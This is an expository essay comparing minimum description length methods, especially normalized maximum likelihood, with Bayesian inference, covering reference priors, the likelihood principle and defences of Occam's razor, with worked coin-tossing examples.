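When choosing between a fair coin and a coin with unknown probability of heads θ, NML and the Jeffreys mixture pick the same model for every possible result of 100 tosses. Whether using NML is therefore Bayesian reasoning depends on what Bayesian reasoning requires. Grünwald separates the principle that probability distributions represent uncertainty and provide a basis for prediction from the principle that all inference goes through a prior and a posterior. The first principle holds in MDL, though MDL treats distributions mainly as code lengths. The second does not hold in MDL, which allows any code that does nearly as well as the best-fitting member of the model and gives Bayesian mixtures no special status among such codes.

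### What a prior is for

Rissanen wanted a theory without a true distribution, and wrote in a 1989 book that conclusions drawn from assuming one may be "entertaining but quite irrelevant to the task at hand", which is to learn useful properties of the data. On this view, a model is a language for describing data, and noise is whatever can't be shortened using that language. The binary digits of π, for instance, look like tosses of a fair coin, so they count as noise relative to the coin model, although a short computer program can print them.

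A prior is then a tool for getting short codes. Grünwald argues that this view makes better sense of using models known to be false, such as spam filters that treat the words of an email as independent. A strict Bayesian who puts a prior on such a model is certain that it contains the truth, while knowing that it doesn't. Someone who only wants a short code doesn't have this conflict, though a false model's forecasts are no better as a result. Grünwald concedes that some versions of Bayesian philosophy also avoid the conflict.

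Grünwald's quickest argument that MDL is not a special case of Bayesian inference concerns software that can't always find the best-fitting parameter. MDL can replace the probability of the data under the best-fitting value with their probability under whatever value the software returns, and then normalise as before. If the software always returns θ = 1/2, the complexity of the coin model for two tosses falls from 0.916 nats to zero. Grünwald points out that no Bayesian textbook contains a distribution built this way. That shows Bayesians have not used one, but not that they couldn't. In this example, a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair would make the same forecast.

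Bernardo agrees that a reference prior does not express belief, but considers its use completely Bayesian. In *Non-informative priors do not exist*, an interview by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997), he interprets probability as personal belief, yet describes these priors as merely positive functions for formal use in Bayes' theorem. He would not always bet according to the resulting posterior, which describes what one could conclude if prior knowledge were such that the data dominated. Readers can compare it with their own posterior to see how much their prior opinions affect their conclusions.

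This explains how one model can have different reference priors for different quantities of interest. Nobody could hold them all as beliefs at once, but a statistician can use each one to answer a different hypothetical question.

The physicist David MacKay saw much less of a gap between codes and beliefs. In a reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman, published in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay matched each probability P with a message of length log(1/P) and suggested replacing "simpler explanation" with "briefer explanation". For two-part codes over a discrete set of hypotheses, the translation is exact. The length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis is

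−log(prior probability × likelihood),

so the shortest message states the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

Chris Wallace's minimum message length (MML) method also works this way. Its two-part codes minimise the expected message length under a subjective prior, whereas NML minimises worst-case regret. According to Grünwald, MML gives Bayesians a sound way to report a single hypothesis when they need one. A biologist reconstructing an evolutionary tree, for example, can learn little from an average of many different trees.

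But a code length doesn't have to express a belief. A ship's crew might reserve the shortest signal for a distress call because it is urgent, even though distress is rare. The signal lengths then define a probability distribution in which a distress call is the most likely message, but the crew doesn't expect that. MacKay's translation therefore leaves open whether anyone should believe the distribution that matches a code.

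Bernardo has a stronger argument, based on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities don't depend on the order of the observations, and the forecasts for sequences of different lengths are consistent with one another. The forecaster then acts exactly as though there were a prior over some parameter. Anyone who accepts these two conditions is therefore committed to a prior, though the theorem doesn't specify which one. The Jeffreys mixture for the coin satisfies both conditions. NML violates the second because its forecasts depend on the horizon, so Bernardo's argument doesn't make NML Bayesian.

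### Karabatsos and Walker's derivation

Karabatsos and Walker (2006), in *On the normalized maximum likelihood and Bayesian decision theory*, derived NML model selection from Bayesian premises. As Grünwald and Navarro explain in *NML, Bayes and true distributions* (2009), the derivation has three steps:

1. An unknown distribution G generates the data. The prior on G is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over unrestricted distributions, with its strength reduced to zero. The forecast for new observations is then just the distribution of the observations already seen.
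2. The analyst must pick one parameter value from one of the models. The cost is its expected divergence from G, plus a penalty that depends only on the model and the sample size.
3. The penalty is log C, the model's parametric complexity.

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, for example, the first step assigns heads a probability of 0.6 on each new toss. The best parameter value is therefore θ = 0.6, with an expected log loss of 67.30 nats on another 100 tosses, compared with 69.31 for a fair coin. Adding the penalty of 2.58 nats for the free parameter raises the loss for θ = 0.6 to 69.88, so the analyst selects the fair coin, as they would using NML.

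Karabatsos and Walker derived NML using a true distribution, so they concluded that it is "a meaningless point" that the definition of NML does not include one. They also noted that NML sometimes agrees with Bayes factors, which in their view assume that one of the models is true.

Grünwald and Navarro accept the mathematics but object that the third step assumes the complexity term instead of deriving it. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2.58, the same derivation would yield AIC and select the biased coin. In their example, a penalty of zero for "Favorite Model X" and infinity for every other model would yield a criterion that always selects Favorite Model X. In Shtarkov's theorem, by contrast, log C follows from the minimax problem.

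The prior is also peculiar. For a coin, it is the limit of the Beta(a, a) prior as a goes to zero, and after three heads in three tosses it gives a fourth head probability one. Maximum likelihood makes the same mistake, which both MDL and ordinary Bayesian inference avoid. Grünwald and Navarro add that Bayesians normally need no separate penalty for complexity, because averaging the likelihood over a prior already accounts for it. Karabatsos and Walker need one because they judge each model by its best parameter value.

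The conclusion also doesn't follow, because one proof that assumes a true distribution doesn't show that every other proof must. The same reply applies to Bayes factors, since Shtarkov's derivation is valid whether or not another derivation leads to a similar formula.

Grünwald and Navarro use "agnostic" to mean that the method's design does not rely on a true distribution. They contrast NML with AIC, whose penalty corrects for an average bias, assuming that the models contain the true distribution or can approximate it. Suppose a machine alternates heads and tails for 100 tosses. A Markov chain in which each toss depends on the previous one can encode the sequence in about 6 nats using Jeffreys mixtures, while a fair-coin model needs 69. The chain describes the sequence better, even though no random process produced it.

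They also give a guarantee for any finite list of models. If the best predictor in one model has a lower average log loss than the best predictors in the others, NML eventually selects that model, whatever produced the data. AIC does too, because its penalty becomes negligible. The guarantee can fail for an infinite list. Grünwald and Navarro call its dependence on log loss a weak spot, since the best model may differ under another measure of error.

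They also concede to Karabatsos and Walker that infinite complexity makes NML in its simple form useless for many practical problems. They suspect that some researchers, including themselves, have overemphasised NML. MDL has at least four other good ways to construct codes, including Bayesian mixtures.

Karabatsos and Walker continued the exchange with a rejoinder in 2009. A Bayesian can make a better case without their Dirichlet process. For data with finitely many possible values, Komaki's theorem implies that a forecaster who cares only about expected loss under the model can do at least as well with a Bayesian predictor or a limit of Bayesian predictors as with any other. But the theorem assumes that the model contains the true distribution, which Rissanen refused to assume.

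A more natural way to read NML as Bayesian is to treat the probability it assigns to the data as if it were a mixture probability. If the models have equal prior probabilities, NML then selects the most probable one. In *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*, Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald describe a variant of NML that also takes prior probabilities into account, and find it closely related to the Bayes factor. This comparison between models is Bayesian in form, but the probabilities it compares don't come from anyone's beliefs about θ.

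### Data that never occurred

The *likelihood principle* says that the evidence about a parameter depends on the data only through the likelihood of what was observed. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 3 heads, the last of them on the final toss. The likelihood is θ³(1 − θ)⁹, whether the plan was to toss 12 times or to stop at the third head. According to the likelihood principle, the plan should make no difference to what one concludes about θ. It makes a difference to all the methods in this table:

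| | Planned 12 tosses | Planned 3 heads |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value against a fair coin | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Jeffreys' prior, up to a constant | θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) | θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2) |
| Forecast of another head | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| NML's parametric complexity | 1.62 nats | infinite |

The prior changes because Fisher information is an average over possible data. One toss has Fisher information 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and it takes r/θ tosses on average to get r heads. The information in the second design is therefore r/[θ²(1 − θ)], and its square root gives the prior in the table. If θ is small, the experimenter will collect many tosses and can distinguish between closer values of θ, so Jeffreys' prior gives small values more weight.

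NML depends on the experimental design even when its complexity is finite. Suppose one experimenter plans two tosses, and another plans to stop after the first head or after two tosses, whichever comes first. Both observe a tail followed by a head. In the first design, the Shtarkov sum is 2.5, so this result has NML probability 0.100. In the second, the possible results are H, TH and TT, with maximum likelihoods 1, 1/4 and 1. These sum to 2.25, so TH has NML probability 0.111. The probabilities differ only because the two plans treat sequences that begin with a head differently, even though neither experimenter saw such a sequence.

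Subjective Bayesians mainly criticise priors derived from models for depending on the experimenter's plan. They argue that the plan is normally no evidence about the coin, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about θ. Bernardo gave Irony and Singpurwalla two answers. The foundational answer is that the prior describes the knowledge that would let the data dominate. This depends on what the experiment can reveal, so a different experiment calls for a different prior. The practical answer is that nobody can specify detailed personal beliefs about the many parameters of a complex model.

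The first answer works if the posterior is only a standard for comparison, but not if a scientist adopts it as an opinion, because two scientists with the same data and background knowledge would then disagree about the coin. Once the prior is fixed, however, the posterior depends only on the likelihood, so the violation comes only from the choice of prior. The same is true of NML whenever it matches a mixture at a given horizon.

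In MDL, a coding problem has to include a list of possible messages, so the code naturally depends on that list. Treating the resulting code length as a measure of evidence is still questionable when the experimenter has no definite plan. One solution is to use the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior under every stopping rule, which obeys the likelihood principle for coin tossing. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the two priors in the table give probabilities of 0.599 and 0.597 that the next toss is a head.

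### Minimax as a norm of belief

Worst-case reasoning does not remove the need for prior assumptions, and on its own it doesn't lead to learning. A forecaster who minimised the worst-case log loss, instead of the regret, would give every sequence of coin tosses the same probability, and so would forecast 1/2 even after 99 heads in a row. Minimising regret leads to learning because regret compares the forecaster with the best-fitting coin. This comparison is worth making only if some coin is likely to predict well, so choosing the model means making an assumption about the world that the minimax rule does not supply.

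The rule also ignores whatever the model leaves out. Most people would value a ticket at about 50p if it paid £1 when two tosses of an ordinary coin from their pocket gave the same result. Under NML for two tosses, the ticket is worth 80p, under the Jeffreys mixture 75p, and under the capacity-achieving mixture 94p. These values are higher because all three methods allow for biased coins that nobody expects to find in a pocket. The values also differ, so guarding against the worst case doesn't determine a belief until we specify the loss.

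A forecaster can build in some knowledge. If θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, NML's price falls to 59p. Bernardo also allows reference priors that use partial information, by maximising the missing information subject to constraints. For a location parameter, such as the mean of a normal distribution, fixing the prior mean and variance gives a normal prior. But such constraints are judgements too, and the more of them we add, the closer we come to specifying an ordinary prior.

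The minimax rule is easier to defend for forecasts that people with different opinions must share. A Bayesian mixture over coins never gives a sequence more probability than the coin that fits it best in hindsight. So, for 100 tosses, NML's log loss can exceed the mixture's by at most 2.58 nats, whatever the prior. People who disagree about θ can all accept this limit on what they lose by using NML instead of their own forecasts. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gains nothing from the extra loss, but a scientist writing for strangers may reasonably accept it.

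### What happens to Occam's razor?

MacKay considered Bayesian inference an automatic form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. In his example, a parameter α controls the smoothness of a curve fitted to data. Smaller values of α allow wigglier curves, which would fit the data better, but the posterior usually peaks at a larger value. Similarly, Bayesian inference favours the fair coin after 60 heads in 100 tosses because the alternative spreads its probability over more possible results.

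This depends on how we divide the prior probability. If the fair coin and the Jeffreys mixture each have prior probability 1/2, the fair coin starts out about 150 times as probable as all the coins with θ between 0.595 and 0.605 together. Under a smooth prior over all coins, the probability that θ is exactly 1/2 would be zero. Bayes factors therefore show what follows if we set aside a share of the prior probability for a simple hypothesis, not that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

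Grünwald defends Occam's razor as a strategy for small samples, without implying that simple models are more likely to be true. If the true curve is exponential, no polynomial is correct, but MDL starts with polynomials of low degree and chooses higher degrees as data accumulate, approaching the true curve. Grünwald also argues that the best fit in a simple model reliably indicates how well it will predict. For example, after three heads, a fair-coin model has a loss of 0.693 nats per toss and will have the same loss on every later toss. The best-fitting model, in which the coin always lands heads, has no loss so far, but its loss will be infinite if a tail comes up.

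Grünwald responds to the charge that simplicity is arbitrary by arguing that NML's complexity doesn't depend on how we label the parameters. It does depend on which models we choose to consider. For example, the Markov chains in which each coin toss can depend only on the last include two subsets with a single parameter each. One contains the chains whose tosses are independent, and the other contains those that repeat the previous result with the same probability after heads as after tails. If we recorded only whether each toss matched the one before, the second subset would be the ordinary coin model. Grünwald sees good reasons for starting with independent tosses, but no evidence that they are more likely to be the truth. We have to favour some models over others, since treating all chains of every order alike would lead to extreme overfitting.

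Gelman doubts that simpler models should be preferred at all. Social scientists study complicated systems, and Gelman would rather keep many parameters and model how they vary than set most of them to zero. Suppose a large batch of coins has an average θ of 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, and we toss each coin ten times. Using 0.5 for every coin gives a mean squared error of 0.010, and using each coin's own fraction of heads gives 0.024. Moving each fraction about 70% of the way towards 0.5 gives 0.007, so the best of the three methods keeps a separate parameter for every coin. The example counts against choosing models with few parameters, but not against judging forecasts by code length. MDL can also use a model with a parameter for every coin, because a mixture with a prior estimated from the whole batch is still a code.

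Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, also reject the common view that Bayesian analysis should end with posterior probabilities for competing models. If they are right, NML and Bayes factors agree on a calculation that data analysis doesn't need as its final step.

In his separate notes on *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, Cosma Shalizi calls one-part codes such as NML "remarkably ingenious", but he has two doubts about MDL in general. Two-part codes require choosing a coding scheme for models, and it isn't clear to him that MDL does much better in practice than other penalties, or sometimes even than plain maximum likelihood. The recovery rates for coins give some support to the second doubt, since AIC and BIC sometimes did better than NML.

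In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Shalizi also disputes that learning theory can explain or prove the razor. The usual argument is that a simple rule that classifies past examples well will probably keep doing so. Suppose we list 1,000 rules before seeing any data. A rule with an error rate of at least 10% classifies 100 independent examples perfectly with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one such rule on the list does so is at most 2.7%. This calculation depends on the number of rules, not their length, so a list of 1,000 very long programs would have the same guarantee. Short rules matter only because there are few of them. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* likewise denies that such results give an epistemic justification for the razor, and traces this conclusion to Judea Pearl's work in 1978.

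The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, finds the standard defences of Occam's razor wishful, circular or irrelevant. He proposes to minimise the number of times a scientist changes opinion before reaching the truth. Suppose a biologist estimates the number of beetle species on an island by reporting the number found so far. Each new species forces one change, and no others are needed. A biologist who reports one extra species may have to withdraw it when none turns up, then restore it if one appears later. Shalizi's notes *Occam's Razor* call this nearly the only defence that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world, but find some of its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling. Kelly's defence is separate from the minimax theorems, which limit log loss but not how often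 a forecaster changes models.
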